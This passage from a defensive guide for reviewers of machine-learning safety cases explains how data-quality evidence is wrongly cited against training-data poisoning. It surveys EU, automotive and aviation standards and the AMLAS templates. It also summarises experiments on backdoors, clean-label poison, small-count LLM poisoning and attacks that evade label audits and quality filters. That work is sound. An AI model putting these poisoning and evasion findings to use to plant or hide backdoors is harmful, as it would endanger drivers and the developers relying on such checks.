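The October 2025 draft of CEN's *EN 18286* gives "quality" another meaning, the set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, which for this standard means compliance with the AI Act. Quality in this sense includes cybersecurity, so one could correctly say that a company with no measures against poisoning has a quality problem. A label-accuracy report measures quality in a different sense, and a sentence such as "the provider has shown the quality of its data and systems" could easily mix the two.

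Clause 4.4.2 of the draft lists data and data governance as one requirement, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as another. The provider must choose an approach to comply with each applicable requirement, whether through a harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. For the motorway classifier, the reviewer can ask to see the approach the company chose for each of these two requirements. If the same dataset report appears under both, the company has probably made the mistake described earlier.

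### When the Act applies

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as the motorway classifier, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

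In December 2026, compliance with Article 10 is early and voluntary, and no authority is enforcing the article yet. If a safety case states that the training data comply, the reviewer should ask who assessed compliance and against which text. A company that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of that type without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A safety case for such a system may have no evidence under either article.

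Articles 10 and 15 of the Act do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the laws for each sector instead. If a company sells one classifier for motorway control and another for cars, both articles will apply to the first, but a reviewer has to look at automotive rules for the second. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also moved machinery into Section B, with equivalent requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028.

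### Road vehicles

Two documents matter most for the car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on datasets. Its scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, systematic errors and random hardware faults. A classifier that misses signs in fog fits this description well, since the cause may be a gap in the training images.

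A backdoor also produces unsafe outputs, so a safety team could discuss it under ISO/PAS 8800. But the document's scope does not include deliberate attack as a cause of such outputs, and a team could follow its approach to accidental defects without asking who might want to change the data.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles but doesn't single out training data. Whether a team considers poisoning depends on its threat analysis, which starts with a list of assets, meaning things worth protecting. For the sign classifier, an analysis that includes poisoning might go as follows.

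1. The team lists the training images as an asset and decides that their integrity needs protection.
2. It describes the harm: the car reads a stop sign as a speed limit and drives into a junction.
3. It describes a threat that could lead to the harm, such as a contributor who supplies photographs with yellow squares.
4. It works out the steps the contributor would have to take and how feasible they are.
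5. It rates the risk and decides what to do about it.

The threat analysis depends on its first step, listing what needs protection. The training images usually stay on the developer's servers and never enter the car, so a team that thinks mainly about the vehicle might list the finished model, the computer that runs it and the link for software updates, but not the images. The team could then protect the model file perfectly from the moment training ends, even though the backdoor is already inside. A certificate for ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't show what the team listed, so the reviewer needs to see the threat analysis itself.

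Following the two documents also doesn't ensure that the safety and security teams will work together. ISO/SAE 21434 came out three years before ISO/PAS 8800, so it could not refer to the later document. Someone on the project has to pass the question about training data from one team to the other.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers data quality and security under separate objectives, and the objectives for both mention something that sounds like tampering.

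One data-management objective is for the applicant to set data-quality requirements covering accuracy, completeness, representativeness, origin, traceability and mechanisms that keep data from being corrupted in storage, processing or transmission. For a system that recognises runways, the applicant could compute a checksum for each image when it arrives. The checksums would reveal later changes to the images but not poison that a supplier had already added.

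The information-security objectives require the applicant to identify security risks that affect safety, for both the system and its datasets, including threats specific to machine learning. The applicant must then document how it will reduce those risks and check that the measures work. This analysis should cover a supplier who poisons runway images. If a safety case cites EASA's data-quality objective as evidence against poisoning, the reviewer can accept the point about later corruption and ask for the security analysis to cover the rest.

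EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). The European Commission must also take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extends this duty to more parts of the aviation legislation. The objectives may change during this process, so a safety case should state which issue of the concept paper, or which later rule, it relies on.

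### General standards for safety and security

Developers whose systems have no sector standard for AI may turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment such as sensors and control software working correctly. The document discusses adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs as a separate risk factor from issues such as a changing environment, so it is a good source of questions for a hazard analysis.

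ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so "conforms to ISO/IEC TR 5469" is not a meaningful claim about quality or poisoning. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements. Once a developer cites TS 22440, the reviewer can look for its clauses on data and on malicious inputs and treat them separately.

ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It builds on a code of practice from the British government. One provision requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where the data came from and how they obtained it, because such data may be poisoned and developers may discover this only after training, if at all.

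If researchers later report that someone poisoned a particular website in a particular week, a developer with these records can check whether it took images from the site at that time. The records don't show that the images are clean. They also have little to do with accuracy or balance, so ETSI EN 304 223 cannot replace a data-quality standard. Like EN ISO/IEC 5259-2, it must be cited in the Official Journal before it can support a presumption under the AI Act.

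### The clauses side by side

The table pairs the clauses for each set of rules. A reviewer can use the second column to work out what a conformity claim refers to, and the third to find what else to ask for.

| Rule set | Data quality | Poisoning | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 10 | Article 15(5) | Neither article names the other |
| CEN-CENELEC drafts | prEN 18284 | prEN 18282, clause 10.1 | prEN 18282 does not replace data-governance requirements |
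| EN 18286 (2025 draft) | Clause 4.4.2, item b | Clause 4.4.2, item g, through cybersecurity | One list contains both as separate items |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800, guidance on datasets | ISO/SAE 21434, if the threat analysis includes training data | ISO/SAE 21434 is older and does not refer to ISO/PAS 8800 |
| EASA concept paper | Data-management objectives, including corruption after arrival | Information-security objectives | The security objectives extend to datasets |
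| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirements | Discussion of malicious inputs, no requirements | None that binds a developer |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not its subject | Provision on public training data | None needed for conformity |

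## Finding the step where quality stands in for integrity

Once reviewers have used the right clauses to work out what a data-quality document is evidence for, they need to find where the safety case relies on it. In safety cases for machine learning, a good place to start is the claim that the training data are "sufficient".

### The AMLAS data pattern

That claim is at the top of the data argument in AMLAS, the University of York method that Paterson and colleagues applied to stop signs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide an argument pattern for each of the method's six stages. A pattern is a GSN argument with blanks, which developers fill in for their own system. The third stage is about data, and its pattern has this structure:

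- G3.1: The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - G3.2: The data requirements are good enough to make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. Evidence: a justification report.
  - G3.3: The data meet the data requirements.
    - J3.1: The author's reason for considering these types of data requirement.
    - G3.4: The data meet the relevance requirements. Evidence: validation results.
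    - G3.5: The data meet the completeness requirements. Evidence: validation results.
    - G3.6: The data meet the accuracy requirements. Evidence: validation results.
    - G3.7: The data meet the balance requirements. Evidence: validation results.

Relevance is how well the data match the setting where the system will operate, and completeness is how much of the range of conditions they cover. Accuracy is whether the labels and measurements are correct. Balance is how the examples are distributed, for instance across kinds of sign.

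The validation can be demanding. To check completeness, Hawkins and colleagues combine 43 classes of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction into 16,856 combinations. They want developers to find which combinations are missing from the data and explain why the gaps do not matter. To check accuracy, they suggest having at least three people agree on each label, or asking experts to check a random sample. These are good ways to find accidental defects, but all three people would approve a clean-label poisoned image because its label is correct.

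In this pattern, "sufficient" means only that the data meet a list of requirements (G3.3) and that the list is good enough (G3.2). G3.2 concerns only whether the data make a suitable model possible. The classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored did about as well on ordinary images as an honestly trained one, so poisoned data can produce a model that passes every performance requirement. Unless the safety requirements also cover what the model does when a trigger is present, an expert could truthfully endorse G3.2 for a poisoned dataset.

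The author should deal with this in J3.1, which is for explaining why the chosen types of data requirement are enough. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider at least relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. According to Paterson and colleagues, these four came out of an extensive survey of the literature on data management, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't rule out a fifth. If the safety case relies on the data to keep a car from driving through a stop sign, the author has to consider whether someone may have tampered with the data.

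The author could add a fifth type of requirement, on tampering, with its own goal and evidence. The author could instead explain that a separate security argument covers tampering, and name that argument. The second option fits AMLAS well, since Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to the machine-learning component and warn developers not to use it without other standards. But a GSN justification does not change the meaning of a claim, so excluding tampering in J3.1 would leave G3.1 as broad as before. The author would also have to reword G3.1 or add an assumption.

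Reviewers should look for J3.1 by its content rather than its number, because the diagram in Paterson and colleagues' 2025 paper labels the same justification J2.2, and a developer may have renumbered it again.

### BSI's road-sign detector

A worked example from BSI, the British national standards body, illustrates the four types of requirement. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800 to a detector that locates and classifies road signs. It starts from the same stop-sign hazard as Paterson and colleagues' example. The developers have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all taken on German roads, although the car will drive in the UK. They set aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing, and people outside the development team create a separate verification set.

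Hawkins states the scope at the start. The example covers errors caused by functional insufficiencies, meaning ways in which the component is not good enough for its task even though nothing has broken. It assumes that developers deal elsewhere with random hardware failures and faults in the computing platform, and it doesn't address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. Deliberate poisoning is outside this scope, so the example isn't flawed for omitting it. But a developer who copied the argument and relied on it as evidence against poisoning would be making a mistake.

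The example has five data requirements, DR1 to DR5. The last column of the table covers a clean-label image that an attacker has added to the collection, a photograph of a speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it.

| Requirement | How the developers check it | The attacker's image |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images represent what the car's camera will see | The collection camera differs from the car's but has comparable performance and the same resolution | Passes if the attacker uses a similar camera |
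| DR2: Every sign is one found on UK roads | They look for German signs that do not apply in the UK and remove them | Passes, because the UK has speed-limit signs |
| DR3: Each bounding box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures it | They train the labellers and check a random sample of boxes | Passes with a correctly drawn box |
| DR4: Each kind of sign has the same number of images | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs | Passes unless they happen to discard it |
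| DR5: Images cover every viable combination of conditions | They count the combinations and generate images to fill the gaps | Passes, and may help to fill a gap |

The conditions listed for DR5 include rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obscuration, and the example calls for signs that are unobstructed, 10 per cent covered and 50 per cent covered. A yellow note covers part of a sign. Partly covered signs are less common than clear ones, so someone checking completeness might be pleased to find photographs of signs with notes on them.

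Discarding surplus speed-limit signs offers less protection than it seems to, because it leaves the attacker's share of the class roughly the same. If the developers keep a random third of the signs, they will lose about two-thirds of both the attacker's images and the honest ones.

As worded, DR3 covers the box around the sign, so it would allow a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as long as the box contained the whole sign. Hawkins offers it only as one example of an accuracy requirement, and a real project would presumably add another for the class label. Still, the example shows why a reviewer should read the requirement itself before accepting a statement that "the data meet the accuracy requirements".

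Some ways of influencing the detector do not involve the German photographs. The developers use mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. They also save time and money by starting from the weights of a neural network in an autonomous truck. These weights, the numbers a model learns in training, came from whatever images the truck's developers used. Hawkins justifies the reuse on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar, which is a sensible reason to expect faster learning. But DR1 to DR5 apply to the new images, so a developer could meet all five and still inherit a backdoor from the truck's network.

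The internal test data can be poisoned too. If an attacker's images were in the collection before the developers split it, about a fifth of those images will end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. In a wrong-label attack, a model that has learned the backdoor will then score better on them than one that hasn't. The separate verification set avoids this problem only if its images come from a source the attacker could not reach. Having a different team collect the images doesn't guarantee that, because the team may use the same supplier.

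ISO/PAS 8800 does require, as Hawkins lists it, that verification provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is functionality that the developer did not intend, so a reviewer of a real case can ask what the developer did to look for one. The robustness result in the BSI example would not answer that question, because it shows only that the chosen model keeps the required precision in fog, up to a haze level of 0.5.

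### Three forms of the mistake

A developer could build a faulty argument from this material in at least three ways: leaving out the integrity claim, using one word in two senses, or citing quality evidence for an integrity claim. The fragments below are invented but use the evidence from BSI's example.

#### Omission

In an omission, someone reads "sufficient" as though it covered everything that could be wrong with the data.

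- Goal 1: The training data do not contribute to any hazard.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: The training data are sufficient.
- Evidence for Goal 2: Validation results for DR1 to DR5.

The evidence is relevant to Goal 2, which may well be true in the AMLAS sense. But Goal 2 is not enough to establish Goal 1, because poisoned images could meet all five requirements and still cause a hazard.

A missing goal is hard to notice because nothing on the diagram marks its absence. It helps to read upwards from the quality claim and check what the rest of the argument infers from it. The reviewer can then suppose that 100 of the images are poisoned and work out which claims would be false. Here Goal 1 would be false while Goal 2 and its evidence would still be true, so the argument needs either another goal beneath Goal 1 or a narrower Goal 1.

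This test also distinguishes an omission from a legitimate limit on scope. If Goal 1 were "Functional insufficiencies in the training data do not contribute to any hazard", the imagined poisoning would not make it false. The argument would be incomplete as a case for the whole car, but not mistaken.

#### Equivocation

An author can easily equivocate on the word "integrity".

- Goal 1, in the data section: The integrity of the training data is assured.
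- Context for Goal 1: Integrity means accuracy and completeness.
- Evidence for Goal 1: Validation results for DR3 and DR5.
- Goal 2, in the security section: No attacker has influenced the detector through its training data.
- Evidence for Goal 2: See Goal 1.

The first three lines are consistent with ISO/IEC 27000's definition of integrity as accuracy and completeness. The last line is faulty because it switches to the protective sense of the word. With the definition substituted for the word, it becomes "The training data are accurate and complete, so no attacker has influenced the detector," which few reviewers would accept.

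Like "integrity", the words "clean", "trusted", "validated" and "verified" can mean different things in different fields. Data scientists clean a dataset by removing duplicates and repairing bad records, while a security engineer may call data clean if nobody has planted anything in them. Often different people write the data and security sections, and each uses the word correctly for their own field. The error appears only when someone joins the two sections, so cross-references between them deserve particular attention.

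#### Over-citation

Over-citation is the reverse of omission. The author states the integrity claim, often very well, and puts a quality document underneath it.

- Goal: Nobody has deliberately shaped the training data, at source or later, to change the detector's behaviour.
- Evidence 1: Certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 5259-2.
- Evidence 2: Validation results for DR1 to DR5.

This form should be the easiest to find, because the claim and the unsuitable evidence are next to each other. It is harder to find when an author cites a dozen documents and one or two of them bear on the claim. The reviewer then has to open each document and look for a check whose result would probably have changed if someone had poisoned the data. A record showing that the images came straight from the developer's own cameras might contain such a check, but a count of images in heavy rain would not.

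Greenwell and colleagues found an example of this in a real safety case, for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. The claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight-crew training design was valid. Three of its four premises were only that people had specified various aspects of the training. Someone can specify a bad training programme in detail, so only the fourth premise was relevant.

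Their taxonomy of 33 fallacies has entries close to all three forms: omission of key evidence, equivocation and irrelevant premise. How to repair each one matters more than its name. An omission needs a new claim or a narrower one, and over-citation needs different evidence. Repairing an equivocation usually means choosing one meaning and writing it out. The author often then finds that the argument also has an omission.

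### Other templates and published cases

Safety cases can also start from templates other than AMLAS, and those templates address malicious data at different points in the argument. A reviewer who knows which template an author followed can predict where the gap is likely to be.

Banks and Ashmore place their tests for poisoning in D4, one of their nine areas, which covers correctness of form and meaning. They suggest that guidance on managing safety-related data can help reduce the risk of poisoning, and that tools for detecting poison may support a stronger argument. They also warn that the nine areas seem necessary but may not be sufficient.

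"Correct" in D4 is therefore broader than "accurate" in AMLAS. An author who combines the two templates might cite the results for DR3 as evidence for D4, and the argument would then omit the tests for poisoning. This would be another equivocation, though neither template contains it.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For a sensor that uses machine learning, they want whoever writes the argument to assess whether the data are sufficient, diverse and validated, and whether they contain the right features. They then list defeaters (recorded reasons for doubting a claim), including that someone has poisoned the datasets.

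The table that summarises the defeaters for that template omits the poisoning defeater. Its 18 rows cover problems such as too little data or over-training, with suggested remedies. An author could follow the table faithfully and never consider an attacker. The nearest row is for data that nobody has validated, and its remedies are more validation checks, diverse data and guidance for labellers. In another template, for a safety monitor, Bloomfield and colleagues note that an inadequate threat model is an important problem but place security outside the scope of their guidance. The defeater in the text is still valuable, and a reviewer can ask an author who used these templates how the case answers it.

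*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, presents a tool that lets data scientists build parts of an assurance case in the programming notebooks they already use. The paper's case covers test data instead of training data, and requires that developers did not use the test data to build the model, that the data represent the intended use, and that each input is linked to the correct outcome. The example automatically flags suspicious labels on traffic-sign images for people to check and correct. Reviewers should ask which version of the data and model any certificate covers, and the tool would help answer this because it records the versions each result applies to.

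Jöckel and colleagues do not discuss malicious data, and their three characteristics would give little protection against a backdoor. The more faithfully a test set represents ordinary roads, the less likely it is to include the trigger. Their label check, confident learning, flags labels that differ from a model's predictions. It could well find a few mislabelled stop signs, but it would have no basis for flagging a clean-label image. If many stickered stop signs carry the same wrong label, it could miss those too, because the model may learn to predict that label.

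The fullest published case is for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages of AMLAS and published the 34 documents and datasets it calls for. They explain that they left security out, and rated it low among their quality priorities, because they also followed ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards from a vehicle's intended functions but excludes hostile attacks.

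The background section and the product description clearly exclude security, but the data argument is in an appendix, where the top claim is again that the data are sufficient. The justification there is an analysis of which road users and objects can appear in the simulator. This is a good reason for the detailed requirements on pedestrians' ages, speeds and angles, but it does not address tampering. Someone who copied only the appendix would lose the statement that security is out of scope. When an author reuses a published case, a reviewer should check whether the scope was copied along with the argument.

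SMIRK's developers had some useful evidence they could have used to argue against tampering. Scripts generated all the images, so anyone with the scripts and the simulator can generate them again and compare them with the stored files. The developers also trained the pedestrian detector without any pre-trained weights, so it could not inherit a backdoor the way BSI's detector could from the truck. Neither fact rules out tampering with the scripts or the simulator, but both bear on the integrity claim more directly than the requirement that every pedestrian have a correct label.

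### Why reviewers miss the step

Two careful people can find different faults in the same safety argument. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two reviewers independently read nine pages of GSN from the case about vertical distance between aircraft. One found 15 fallacies and the other 18. Together they found 29, so only four were on both lists. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a fault that the argument repeated many times.

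That doesn't explain the results for omissions. Across the study's three safety cases, the two reviewers identified five omissions of key evidence, none of which both of them found. In the aircraft case, each reviewer also found two misleading uses of language, again with no overlap. These numbers are small, and the study was meant to collect fallacies, not to measure agreement. Still, the quality mistake can take the form of an omission or ambiguous wording, and one reviewer seems to be a weak safeguard against either.

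Reviewers also find what they have been trained to look for. SMIRK's developers held a formal inspection of their data requirements with people from all the partner organisations. Each reviewer studied the document alone, from a perspective suited to their expertise, before a joint meeting. This thorough procedure produced the evidence that the requirements were good enough. But all the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, and since the project had excluded security, nobody had reason to read the requirements as an attacker would. A project that wants to claim integrity could use the same procedure and ask one reviewer to take the attacker's perspective.

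Even an expert may not look hard if everyone already believes the system is safe. The Nimrod Review, led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006. The aircraft's safety case had missed the fire risks that led to the accident. According to passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed compliance-only exercises and process-only audits among the failings of the military's safety cases.

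The Nimrod case did not involve training data or attackers, and the inquiry, coming after an accident, had the benefit of hindsight. But a reviewer could easily make the same assumption about BSI's detector. The detector could read signs correctly for a million miles without ever encountering the trigger, yet that record may lead the reviewer to feel that its data must be fine and that the data section is a formality.

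Compliance evidence makes it easier to complete a safety case as a formality. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that arguing that a developer followed the process in a standard cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. A reviewer of BSI's detector could confirm that the developers defined, collected and validated the data in the prescribed order, and never consider whether those steps could find poison. Haddon-Cave recalls that the Nimrod Review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". For training data, this would mean first considering how the images could make the car dangerous, and only then turning to the certificates.

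Language models may be able to help as second reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four of them on assurance cases in GSN and found that they could detect and describe some quality problems, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 doing best. The models also invented problems and wrote comments too general to help a developer much, so the study concluded that people had to stay involved. Newer models are considerably more capable and may do better. A narrow task would probably suit them better than a general request for a review. For example, a model could list every document cited under an integrity claim and quote the check in each one that could have detected tampering. A human reviewer can verify the list by opening the documents.

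## What experiments show about poisoned data that pass quality checks

Researchers can test whether a particular check would have caught tampering. They poison a dataset, train a model on it and usually report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Some researchers also clean the poisoned data before training and measure how much of the attack survives.

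Studies of poisoning seldom include a score for completeness or balance. Jung and colleagues computed ISO/IEC measures, but on data with accidental errors. A reviewer therefore has to estimate some quality scores from the number of poisoned examples, and these estimates are weaker evidence than a direct test.

### Label accuracy

Label checks are most likely to catch poison that has wrong labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested an attack that changes labels but not images. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and the attacker mislabelled 1,500 of them, or 3 per cent. The attack aimed to make the model, a ResNet-32 neural network, classify trucks with the trigger as deer, and the model did so for 99.7 per cent of them. Its clean accuracy was 89.5 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for a model trained on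 correct labels.

An inspector who checked every label would score this dataset at about 0.97, which fails the 0.99 threshold in the road-sign example. Even a random sample of 200 labels would contain about six wrong ones. Label inspection would probably stop this attack, even if the inspectors didn't realise the errors were deliberate.

Smaller attacks can fit within the threshold. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,209 training images, according to *Q-Detection* (2025). *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes an attack that poisons 0.5 per cent of these images, or about 196. If all 196 were mislabelled and every other label was right, label accuracy would be 0.995. The attack still succeeded 71 to 90 per cent of the time after each of three defences that fine-tune the trained model.

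Developers can also search for wrong labels automatically. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a method for finding ordinary label errors, which found several in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that people had presumed error-free. Dey and Islam used this method to choose 2,981 images to delete from the poisoned truck data, then retrained the model. Attack success fell from 99.7 to 51.3 per cent. In a second test, where the attacker wanted the model to classify dogs as cats, attack success fell from 94.7 to 67.3 per cent after 2,728 deletions.

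A different label audit did much better with the same number of deletions, leaving attack success at 0.2 per cent for the trucks and about 25 per cent for the dogs. The audit compares each image with the average of each class, using features from a public image model that was not trained on the dataset's labels.

Dey and Islam also tried a check that compares each label with the labels of similar images, and its results depended heavily on the features used. On the dog data, the check scored 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with the public model's features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If developers report only "we ran label-error detection" in a safety case, the result could be anything from near-complete removal to an attack that still works two times in three.

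An attacker who knows the audit can avoid it. When Dey and Islam gave the attacker their scoring code, the class-average audit found only 1.4 per cent of the false labels in the dog data. But avoiding a check can make the attack much weaker. No truck in the dataset looks enough like a deer for the similar-images check to accept the false label, so an attacker who had to pass that check had a success rate of only 0.2 per cent with trucks. This is some of the best evidence for label checks, because the check weakened the attack even though the attacker had planned for it.

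These results do not apply to clean-label poisoning, which leaves labels correct and so cannot lower a label-accuracy score. *Mirage* (2026), which describes a clean-label attack on the laser sensors of driverless cars, notes that such poison passes label-consistency checks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends label auditing for wrong-label attacks and other methods for clean-label ones.

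### Completeness and representativeness

Completeness can mean that no values are missing, or that the data cover the intended range of conditions. Jung and colleagues tested the first sense. When they deleted half the cells in their hospital table, the score for value completeness fell by 0.493. When they swapped values within columns, the score did not change. A completeness check could therefore detect an attacker removing data, but probably not altering them.

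The main difficulty for coverage and representativeness is that an attacker may need very little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

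The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, so a breakdown of that text by language, subject or date would look the same with or without them.

A finished chatbot might not be compromised by 250 poisoned documents. In further tests by Souly and colleagues, backdoors planted during pretraining did not persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though the paper cites other work in which backdoors did persist in larger models. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as the clean data grew from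 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Adding clean data can strengthen a poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written when instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean lists, whose requests did not contain the name, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

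Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 mislabelled images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner. When trained on only these and some clean images of other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent, while the error on digits without the patch stayed at or below 0.3 per cent. The patch worked on 0s to 4s with or without the extra images, so the clean data mainly extended the attack to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

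This matters to a developer who buys images in batches and might train a trial model on one supplier's batch, see nothing wrong, and then add the batch to a large clean collection to improve coverage. The trial would give the developer little evidence about the combined data. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and a digit classifier, using poison they made themselves. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

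Developers sometimes fill gaps in coverage with synthetic images, as in BSI's road-sign example, and the image generator may be poisoned. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which poisoning the generator lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on its images from 84.1 to 82.7 per cent and raised attack success from 11.6 to 90.6 per cent. The poison had a negligible effect on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. A developer who used FID to approve synthetic images would probably have approved this generator.

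### Balance

Class balance is easiest to check when the expected number of examples in each class is known. CIFAR-10 normally has 5,000 training images per class. In Dey and Islam's dog test, 1,416 of the 1,500 false labels were on pictures of dogs, and 1,499 of the 1,500 were "cat". The poisoned dataset would therefore have about 3,600 images labelled as dogs and 6,500 labelled as cats, and would clearly fail a requirement for equal classes.

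The developer might then fix the imbalance without investigating its cause. If they discard cats at random until 5,000 remain, the balance check will pass. But as with BSI's surplus speed-limit signs, the attacker's share of the class will stay at about 23 per cent, leaving roughly 1,150 false labels.

Class counts are harder to judge in real traffic-sign data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes GTSRB as intrinsically imbalanced across its 43 classes. An average class has about 912 images, so adding 196 to one class would be noticeable, but only to someone who knew how large that class should be. If the attacker instead alters images already in the dataset and leaves their labels alone, every class count stays the same.

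### Consistency and outlier checks

Consistency checks look for contradictions, such as a postcode that doesn't match its city. Of the measures Jung and colleagues tested, semantic consistency changed the most when values were swapped, falling by 0.887. This measure learns from clean data which values go together, so it can detect a value that is plausible on its own but wrong for its row. Such a check might well catch an attacker who alters a table carelessly. However, the test changed half the values at random, and an attacker would probably change far fewer and keep related values consistent.

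A format check is much weaker. Clarke and colleagues kept a poisoned response only if it was a list of whole numbers in the requested format, so all 5,000 examples behind the German backdoor had passed a format check, and none contained a German word. Screens for harmful content can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data that passed a safety screen still made a model misaligned.

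Deduplication removes poison that consists of identical copies. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested it on a store of images and text that a model consults when answering, rather than on training data. Removing images with identical file hashes weakened an attack that reused the same image, but had no effect on a clean-label attack in which the poisoned images were all different. A developer can reasonably cite deduplication as evidence against mass copying, but not against an attacker who varies the files.

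In at least one experiment, an ordinary quality filter flagged all the poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack on language models' training text in which a standard NVIDIA text-quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. A developer who routinely discards low-quality text would have stopped this attack without knowing about it. However, the researchers had not tried to hide the samples, and they expect that further work could make them stealthier. The documents used by Souly and colleagues contained long runs of gibberish, so a quality filter might have caught them too, but that study leaves data filtering to future work.

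Cleaning also works fairly well against poison meant to make a model worse in general. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, combined data sanitisation with training designed to make models more robust. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent against three attacks: random wrong labels, poison aimed at a subgroup and poison based on outliers. These figures do not show how much the cleaning would have achieved alone.

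Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, had surprising success using outlier detection on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with captions. An attacker can backdoor such a model by poisoning only 0.01 per cent of its data. But the poisoned pairs had unusually few close neighbours in the model's internal representation, and general-purpose outlier detectors found them with high accuracy, while some methods designed specifically for backdoors failed. With four processors, Huang and colleagues could clean a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes.

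Their detector also flagged a backdoor that seems to have arisen by accident in the original version of CC3M, a public dataset. Finding a backdoor therefore does not prove that someone planted it, although developers will want to remove it either way.

These detectors used the internal representations of a model already trained on the poisoned data. An ordinary outlier check, for example on brightness or file size, doesn't use them. Dey and Islam tested activation clustering, which looks for an odd group of examples within a class. On the dog data, it scored 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with the public model's. The label audits, by contrast, did far better with the public model. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect may need features from both models.

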